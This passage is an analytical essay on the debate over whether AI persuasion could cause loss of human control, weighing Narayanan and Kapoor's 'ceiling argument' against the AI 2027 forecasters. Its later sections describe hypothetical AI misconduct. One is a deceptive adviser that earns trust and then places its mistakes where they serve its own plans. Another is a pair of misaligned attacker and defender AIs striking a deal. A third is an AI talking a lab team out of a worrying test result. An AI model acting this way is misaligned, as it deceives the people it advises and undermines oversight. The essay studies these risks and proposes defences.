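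Kokotajlo forecast information control in *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story he published in August 2021. By 2024 in the story, campaigns and governments train language models on whether the models' text pushes readers towards a chosen opinion. News feeds "nudge" users away from hate speech, and companies train chatbots partly to convince people to hold better views. By 2026, the internet has split into territories with their own censorship and propaganda, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Small businesses mostly rent their models from large companies such as Google, and the models come with those companies' political filters.

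Much of the essay's technical forecasting has held up well, but its propaganda forecast has not. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander lists AI propaganda's failure to take off among the essay's few misses, and Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed" on this. Musk did buy Twitter and change its politics, but many left-wing users stayed, and people who wanted separate networks built them without much help from AI.

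Kokotajlo used to say that powerful institutions had been slower to use the technology than he feared, but he is no longer sure of this. He suggests that he extrapolated from 2021, when many technology companies leaned left and moderated content accordingly. That became unfashionable, some companies moved towards Trump, and most now have reason to stay on good terms with both parties. Training a chatbot to change people's opinions was also technically difficult, because a company has to measure whether the opinions changed, and ordinary conversations rarely show this. A company could partly solve this problem by paying volunteers and surveying them before and after they chat, as Hackenburg and colleagues did.

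He still accepts that the effect might be as large as he predicted without anyone having noticed, since the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. That is possible, but it makes the prediction very hard to test. The record so far suggests that the ability to slant information arrived roughly when he expected, and that incentives restrained its use more than technical limits did.

### The concession about social media

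Those incentives are less reassuring if the market doesn't penalize companies for harm. Narayanan and Kapoor generally expect that it will. They point to self-driving cars, where companies with poor safety records fell behind, and argue that poorly controlled AI won't make business sense.

"AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, says social media companies have arguably paid too little attention to safety in designing their recommendation algorithms, which are a kind of AI. Competition made this worse when TikTok pushed its rivals to rely more on recommendations. Market forces were arguably not enough to align revenue with the public good, and regulators were slow to act. The main reason the essay gives is that it is extremely hard to attribute harm to a feed. When a car crashes, investigators can usually trace the fault, and the manufacturer's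 reputation suffers at once. But scholars still disagree about how feeds affect people, even after decades of research.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Search summaries, writing assistants and chatbot answers to political questions look much more like social media. A reader can't tell that a summary left something out, and even a researcher with thousands of volunteers may need months to detect the effect. Customers won't switch to a competitor over a harm they don't know about.

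They propose gathering evidence early and requiring more transparency. The experiments on X suggest that outsiders can gather some of this evidence without a company's permission. But Piccardi and colleagues had to tell participants to use X only through its website, because a browser extension can't rerank the feed in a phone app. To run the same test on the app, or on an assistant that summarises someone's messages, researchers would probably need the company's help.

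## Whether the ceiling argument applies to these channels

A feed that hides news reports can change people's opinions without arguing with them, so AI's influence doesn't depend only on whether it argues better than people. The point about other channels is an objection to only one of the ceiling argument's two parts.

### The premise and the inference

The ceiling argument is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest, so persuasion adds little to the danger of people losing control of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor state the first claim outright but only suggest the second, when they remark that control would be especially tractable if worries about superhuman persuasion turned out to be unfounded.

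The inference works best for a confined AI that tries to talk a guard into releasing it, because the guard knows the danger and the AI has nothing to offer but words. Even here, to show that confinement is safe, the inference must also assume that guards can resist the best human con artists almost every time. Con artists do sometimes talk their way past guards, and an AI that only equalled them could do the same.

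Outside that situation, the argument is missing a much larger assumption, that persuasion at the level of top humans would be harmless even if the persuader had millions of listeners, years of their messages or a minister's trust. The premise doesn't support this assumption, so someone can accept the premise and still reject the inference, as Kastner tentatively did when he suggested that top-human political skill could be enough for a takeover.

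In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to their thesis in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. The guide makes the premise easier to defend but less reassuring. Writing about forecasting, they explain that human ability includes the mastery of tools such as AI, so progress in AI can improve both sides of the comparison between humans and AI. If the same goes for persuasion, the premise compares two kinds of persuader and doesn't limit how far either can move listeners. Suppose that AI tools raise the effect of a human team from 8 points to 14, and that an AI working alone also achieves 14. The AI hasn't outperformed the humans, but the team now moves its listeners almost twice as far as it did without the tools.

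They also explain that the irreducible error in forecasting can shrink over time, because better polling improves forecasts. The closest equivalent in persuasion is probably better information about the listener, which an AI companion or office assistant collects every day. Experiments with small amounts of such information have found little benefit.

### What the premise limits in each channel

| Channel | What the premise implies | What human organisations could already do | What AI changes |
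|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to millions | Each conversation moves people about as far as a skilled human could | Parties and charities sent out thousands of canvassers | Cost and number: a conversation costs a few cents, and one operator can run them all |
| Long relationships | A companion's arguments work no better than those of a skilled human in the same position | Churches and salespeople kept in touch with the same people for years | Number and memory: one system can talk daily with millions and keep a record of each |
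| Key decision-makers | An AI adviser is no better than a human one at talking a minister into obvious self-harm | Lobbyists, aides and spies won the trust of particular officials | Memory and common ownership: one model can advise rival offices and write the reports they check |
| Information control | Very little, because nobody has to argue | Newspaper owners and censors chose what people saw | Cost and common ownership: software can judge every item for every reader, and one company can handle search, email and news |

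The ceiling argument applies most strongly to mass conversation, where the total effect depends directly on the effect of each contact, and barely applies to information control.

Common ownership has the least precedent of these changes. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies each running a million copies of their smartest few AIs, which he said would amount to "basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything. The security expert Bruce Schneier makes a less dramatic version of the point in *AI Chatbots and Trust* (Schneier on Security, 2026). He expects AI tools to influence how people learn, write laws and diagnose diseases, which would give for-profit companies more ways to control society than social media did.

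Kokotajlo's figure depends on a few companies staying well ahead and on all copies of a model pursuing the same aims. His point doesn't require those aims to be sinister, though, because organisations that all relied on one model would share its mistakes.

### Acting against one's own interest

The self-interest condition is a fair criticism of tests in which people had little to lose. It is a weaker reason to feel safe, because it is unclear what counts as acting against one's interest.

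If the prediction is about acts that seem harmful at the time, it is almost certainly true, because people rarely do such things. But it would be just as true in a world full of fraud, since victims of investment fraud send money because they expect to get more back. If the prediction is about acts that turn out to be harmful, human fraudsters already make a living by persuading people to do them, and an AI that only matched those fraudsters could still ruin a large number of people.

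Trusted advice is harder to classify. Suppose a politician makes 1,000 decisions and would get 80% of them right alone, while an AI adviser gets 95% right. Following the adviser every time means 50 mistakes instead of 200, so the politician seems to have good reason to follow it. But if the adviser is deceptive, it can make its 50 mistakes on the decisions that matter most to its own plans. Like Rushing's politician, this one never has to be persuaded to do something that looks unwise.

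Persuasion can also harm somebody else while leaving the listener no worse off. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* mentions Bayesian persuasion, an idea from economics in which a prosecutor wins more convictions by choosing what evidence a judge sees, even though the judge knows the prosecutor is doing this. Suppose 30 out of 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. With no evidence, the judge acquits everybody and makes 30 mistakes.

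Now suppose the prosecutor runs a test that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and also three in seven of the innocent ones, which is another 30 people. The chance that an incriminated defendant is guilty is

30 ÷ (30 + 30) = 50%.

That is just enough for the judge to convict all 60. The judge still makes 30 mistakes, but they are now convictions of innocent people. The prosecutor has gone from no convictions to 60 without lying, and the judge has behaved reasonably throughout.

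A minister who relies on evidence selected by an AI could be in the same position as the judge, with the public suffering the harm. The self-interest condition doesn't cover this case, because nobody persuaded the minister to act against their own interest. A stronger will wouldn't help the judge, but a defence lawyer who could order a different test would. This suggests that officials need independent evidence more than training in resisting persuasion.

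The condition offers some protection when a plan requires someone to do something obviously ruinous, such as giving a stranger their life savings or joining a coup that looks likely to fail. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would be very reassuring if every route to a catastrophe included such a step, but the forecasters have described routes that seem to avoid it, because the people involved believe they are protecting their country or doing their jobs.

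### Parties, churches and intelligence services

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that their comparison already includes these channels. They compare AI with teams of humans who have simple automated tools, and a political party with a voter database is a very large team of that kind. Advertisers have long repeated messages millions of times. Churches have kept up relationships with families for generations, and intelligence services specialise in winning the trust of officials. If scale, patience and access were enough to control people, some human organisation would probably have managed it by now.

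This is the best defence of the ceiling argument, although Narayanan and Kapoor don't state it explicitly. East Germany is a good example. By 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and well over 100,000 informants in a country of about 16 million people. The ruling party also controlled the schools, newspapers and broadcasters. The party kept most people obedient for decades but doesn't seem to have convinced them, since its successor won only about 16% of the vote in the free election of March 1990. Many East Germans could watch West German television, and everybody could see the shortages in the shops.

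An AI would face some of the same resistance. It can't talk people out of noticing that prices have doubled. Rival parties and churches would have their own AI, and people who grew up with advertising ignore most of it.

If the defence compares AI with whole organisations, it must include the ones that succeeded. Some parties have taken over countries, and some religious movements have persuaded their members to die. An AI no more persuasive than the most successful political movements in history would still be extremely dangerous. Broadening the comparison therefore makes the premise more likely to be true, but weakens the inference that AI persuasion poses little danger.

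The other weakness is that human organisations meet resistance from their own staff as well as from the people they try to influence. Employees leak documents, quarrel over doctrine and sometimes refuse orders. In Leipzig in October 1989, the authorities assembled a large armed force against about 70,000 demonstrators but did not use it, partly because local officials were unwilling. A limit on how far listeners can be persuaded doesn't show what happens to an organisation that no longer needs most of its staff.

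A rough calculation shows how much replacing staff with AI could reduce the risk of a leak. Suppose an organisation wants to give ten million people 20 minutes of personal attention a week while hiding its real purpose. That takes 3.3 million hours of conversation a week, or about 111,000 full-time staff working 30 hours each. If each of them has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the operation each year, the organisation should expect about 11 leaks a year. If 20 engineers can run the same operation with AI, the expected number falls to 0.002 a year, or one leak every 500 years.

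Real engineers might be more likely to speak out than that, and outsiders can test a chatbot in ways they can't test a canvasser. AI agents may also expose an operation by accident. But the number of people who have to keep quiet has fallen by more than 99%, even if each conversation is only as persuasive as before. So the history of parties and churches supports the premise better than it supports the inference.

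### Limits on what AI can do

Narayanan and Kapoor have other defences that would still hold even if AI became better than humans at persuasion. The most important is limiting AI's power. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but think people can stop capable systems from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe. They expect organisations to give an AI important decisions only after it has done well on less important ones, which would rule out a robot that stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly.

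This is a good answer to worries about clumsy or over-literal machines, but a weaker one to a deceptive adviser, which would do well on unimportant decisions to gain people's trust for important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem that developers should work on throughout a system's use. They point out that defenders can examine the inside of a model, which nobody can do with a human spy.

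Restrictions on access also limit an adviser less than an agent. An AI that isn't authorized to send an email or move money can still recommend that somebody else do it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that when a human has to approve every AI decision, the human tends to approve them without scrutiny, and they prefer methods such as monitoring and making actions reversible. They also warn against giving a model extensive access to a user's personal information. Limiting that access would help against a manipulative assistant too.

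Dividing decisions among several people can be a strong defence. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of persuading any one official to remove a safeguard, and five officials must all agree. If their decisions are independent, the chance of persuading all five is

0.5⁵ = 3.1%.

If all five signers rely on one analysis from the same AI and accept or reject it together, the chance goes back up to 50%. Five signatures then protect the safeguard no better than one. Institutions designed for human advisers may therefore need a new rule that the people who approve a decision should not all get their evidence from the same model.

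The forecasters expect this approach to fail once AI becomes much more capable than people. In its reply, the AI Futures Project compares ordinary computer security with espionage. The CIA presumably has excellent security rules but still has to worry that some employees are Russian spies. For the same reason, the forecasters think developers must eventually make AI systems that don't want to harm people, and that control mainly gives them time to learn how.

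The comparison suits trusted advisers well, since passwords can't stop an authorised employee from lying. It also partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because intelligence agencies have never been sure of everyone's loyalty, so they restrict what each person knows and check reports against independent sources. These precautions don't require perfect loyalty or knowledge of what people are thinking, though they fail fairly often.

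The forecasters also expect the boldest users, rather than cautious institutions, to determine how quickly AI is adopted. They cite media reports from April 2025 that AI might have determined the Trump administration's tariff rates. The evidence was that several chatbots recommended much the same formula when asked. The administration denied that AI had determined the rates. If the reports were right, AI influenced a major economic policy without any attempt at persuasion.

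*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan's interview comments as describing gradual progress over several decades towards AI that can replace people in much of what they do. On that reading, limits on AI's power would have to hold while organisations gave it more work every year. Narayanan and Kapoor also explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, which is a significant gap given how quickly the American armed forces have adopted chatbots for planning and policy.

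### Defences outside the model and AI used for detection

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect companies to be able to train models to refuse every harmful request. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or for phishing, where criminals trick people into revealing passwords. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences where the attack arrives, with filters that catch suspicious emails, browsers that block dangerous sites and staff training.

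The same reasoning applies to political persuasion. A paragraph in favour of lower taxes is harmless when a campaign posts it openly but deceptive when 5,000 fake accounts post it while posing as neighbours. The wording is identical, so the defence has to be based on the accounts. Platforms can check whether the neighbours exist, and a bank can delay a large transfer to a new recipient. Both measures remain useful if the messages get more persuasive, although a very persuasive fraudster might convince a customer to override the bank's warning.

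Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to help defenders, for example by identifying coordinated influence operations. The common control that makes a swarm powerful may also make it easier to detect, since thousands of accounts with one operator have to coordinate. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest judging the danger by the balance between attack and defence, not only by what attackers can do.

The forecasters object that if the attacker's AI and the defender's AI are both misaligned, pursuing goals their makers didn't intend, the two might ignore their instructions and make a deal. This is a serious objection to using one advanced AI to guard against another, but it has less force against a filter for fake accounts, which can be a much simpler program.

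These measures work best when the persuader is an outsider. An email filter can block messages from a stranger, but people don't use one to block the assistant that summarises their email. If the company that supplies the assistant slants the summaries, there may be no false identity to detect and no false statement to remove. Outside testing of the assistant would be more useful in that case.

### Serious but probably not existential

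Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with the forecasters about how bad the damage could get. They think that if AI is a normal technology, the pollution of the information ecosystem and the concentration of power are far more important than the more speculative catastrophes. They expect such harm to come from people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests, with AI amplifying existing instabilities. A slanted chatbot or a well-funded influence operation fits this description fairly well. They call these risks extremely serious but unlikely to be existential, meaning that they would destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future.

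So the two groups could agree that a company might use AI to gain far too much political influence, and still disagree about whether people could reverse it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such problems to the inequality and exploitation of the Industrial Revolution, which did terrible harm but left people able to organise and change things. The forecasters worry about a concentration of power that nobody could later undo.

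In their reply, the forecasters also accuse Narayanan and Kapoor of applying different standards of evidence to the two kinds of risk. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative because the true risk might be zero. The forecasters answer that nobody knows whether AI will damage or improve social trust, either. This seems right, but it doesn't make the two risks equally likely. People have already given chatbots slanted instructions and used AI to deceive others, while a misaligned AI that takes over a country exists only in scenarios.

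A harder problem for Narayanan and Kapoor is that their other defences depend on the institutions that these risks would weaken. Their main policy is resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to cope with unexpected harm. This requires voters to notice problems, journalists to investigate them and governments to respond. If one company strongly influences what all three see, it could delay the response to its own behaviour. A polluted information ecosystem therefore makes other harms harder to fix, though this doesn't show that the damage would be permanent.

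### What both sides have written since

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the forecasters on superhuman ability but not on the other channels. They say they reread the reply, which they attribute to Alexander, several times and couldn't work out exactly where they agreed and disagreed about forecasting and persuasion. They then explain only the forecasting part. They also restate their general view that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the systems, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

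The guide says that the popularity of AI companions and some of the harm from sycophantic models surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had "not materialized". Narayanan and Kapoor also regret not making it clearer that resilience is meant for diffuse harms as well as catastrophes. These remarks fit their emphasis on adapting to surprises, and also show that long relationships became important faster than expected, without anyone having to build a superhuman persuader first.

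In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Narayanan and Kapoor with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, another of the scenario's authors. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini drafted the statement, which doesn't mention persuasion. Both sides agree that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, be careful how much they trust it, and not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. They also agree that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, including government decision-making.

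The rule about autonomous control would stop an AI from setting a tariff but not from recommending one to a tired official. The advice about trust addresses the problem more directly, though the statement doesn't say how an official should apply it to an assistant that is right almost every time. The signatories also agree that AI as capable as top humans in virtually everything would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor's defences may therefore be less relevant to the systems that the forecasters fear most.

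In their May 2026 newsletter essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor separate their argument about misuse from their argument about slow adoption. They note that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, so the outcome depends on the balance between attack and defence. Slow adoption is therefore not an objection to the reply about scale, because an influence operation could start long before most businesses had changed how they work.

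The essay also criticises restricting AI companies because of harm that other people cause with their products. That concern is much weaker when a company slants its own chatbot, since the company would be responsible for the harm. Mandatory testing of a large chatbot's political answers would still be a burden, but it would fall on the organisation with the power to slant them.

Neither the guide nor the joint statement answers the claim that human-level persuasion could be dangerous through other channels. Narayanan's remarks on the Limitless Podcast, about keeping groups of AI systems supervised and using one AI to defend against another, come closer. His case would be stronger if he applied it specifically to influence and explained who would supervise the systems.

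### What the forecasters still have to show

The forecasters also need to show how a small shift in opinion would lead to a dangerous act. Experiments have shown that AI can change what people say about a policy. For this to lead to a loss of control, somebody would have to act on the new opinion, the action would have to weaken an important safeguard, and other people would have to fail to repair it in time. The forecasters describe parts of this sequence in their scenarios but haven't demonstrated it. Rushing suggests that many small decisions could add up to a catastrophe, which makes the sequence more plausible but also harder to test, because Rushing doesn't identify which decisions matter.

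Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that AI 2027 changes little if superhuman persuasion is impossible, which helps explain why the scenario leaves the gap unfilled. He expects a superintelligence to get money because investors would be eager to back it, and government support because of competition with China, neither of which requires exceptional charisma. The scenario is therefore less vulnerable to the ceiling argument, but it also can't serve as evidence that persuasion is dangerous. If investors and officials would have supported the AI anyway, its influence over them may have changed nothing.

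The shortest path probably runs through the AI companies. Alexander thinks that if progress is very fast, safety will depend mostly on the leaders of those companies, their alignment teams and how loudly other employees object. There are few of these people, they use their own models heavily, and most would benefit from believing that a new model is safe. An AI might only have to convince a hesitant team that one worrying test result was a mistake. That small change of opinion could have large consequences, and nobody involved would think they were acting against their own interest.

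Nobody has shown that this would work, but a company could test it without taking a real risk. It could give several teams the same alarming results from a fictional model, let some of them use an AI instructed to play the results down, and compare how many teams in each group approved the release.
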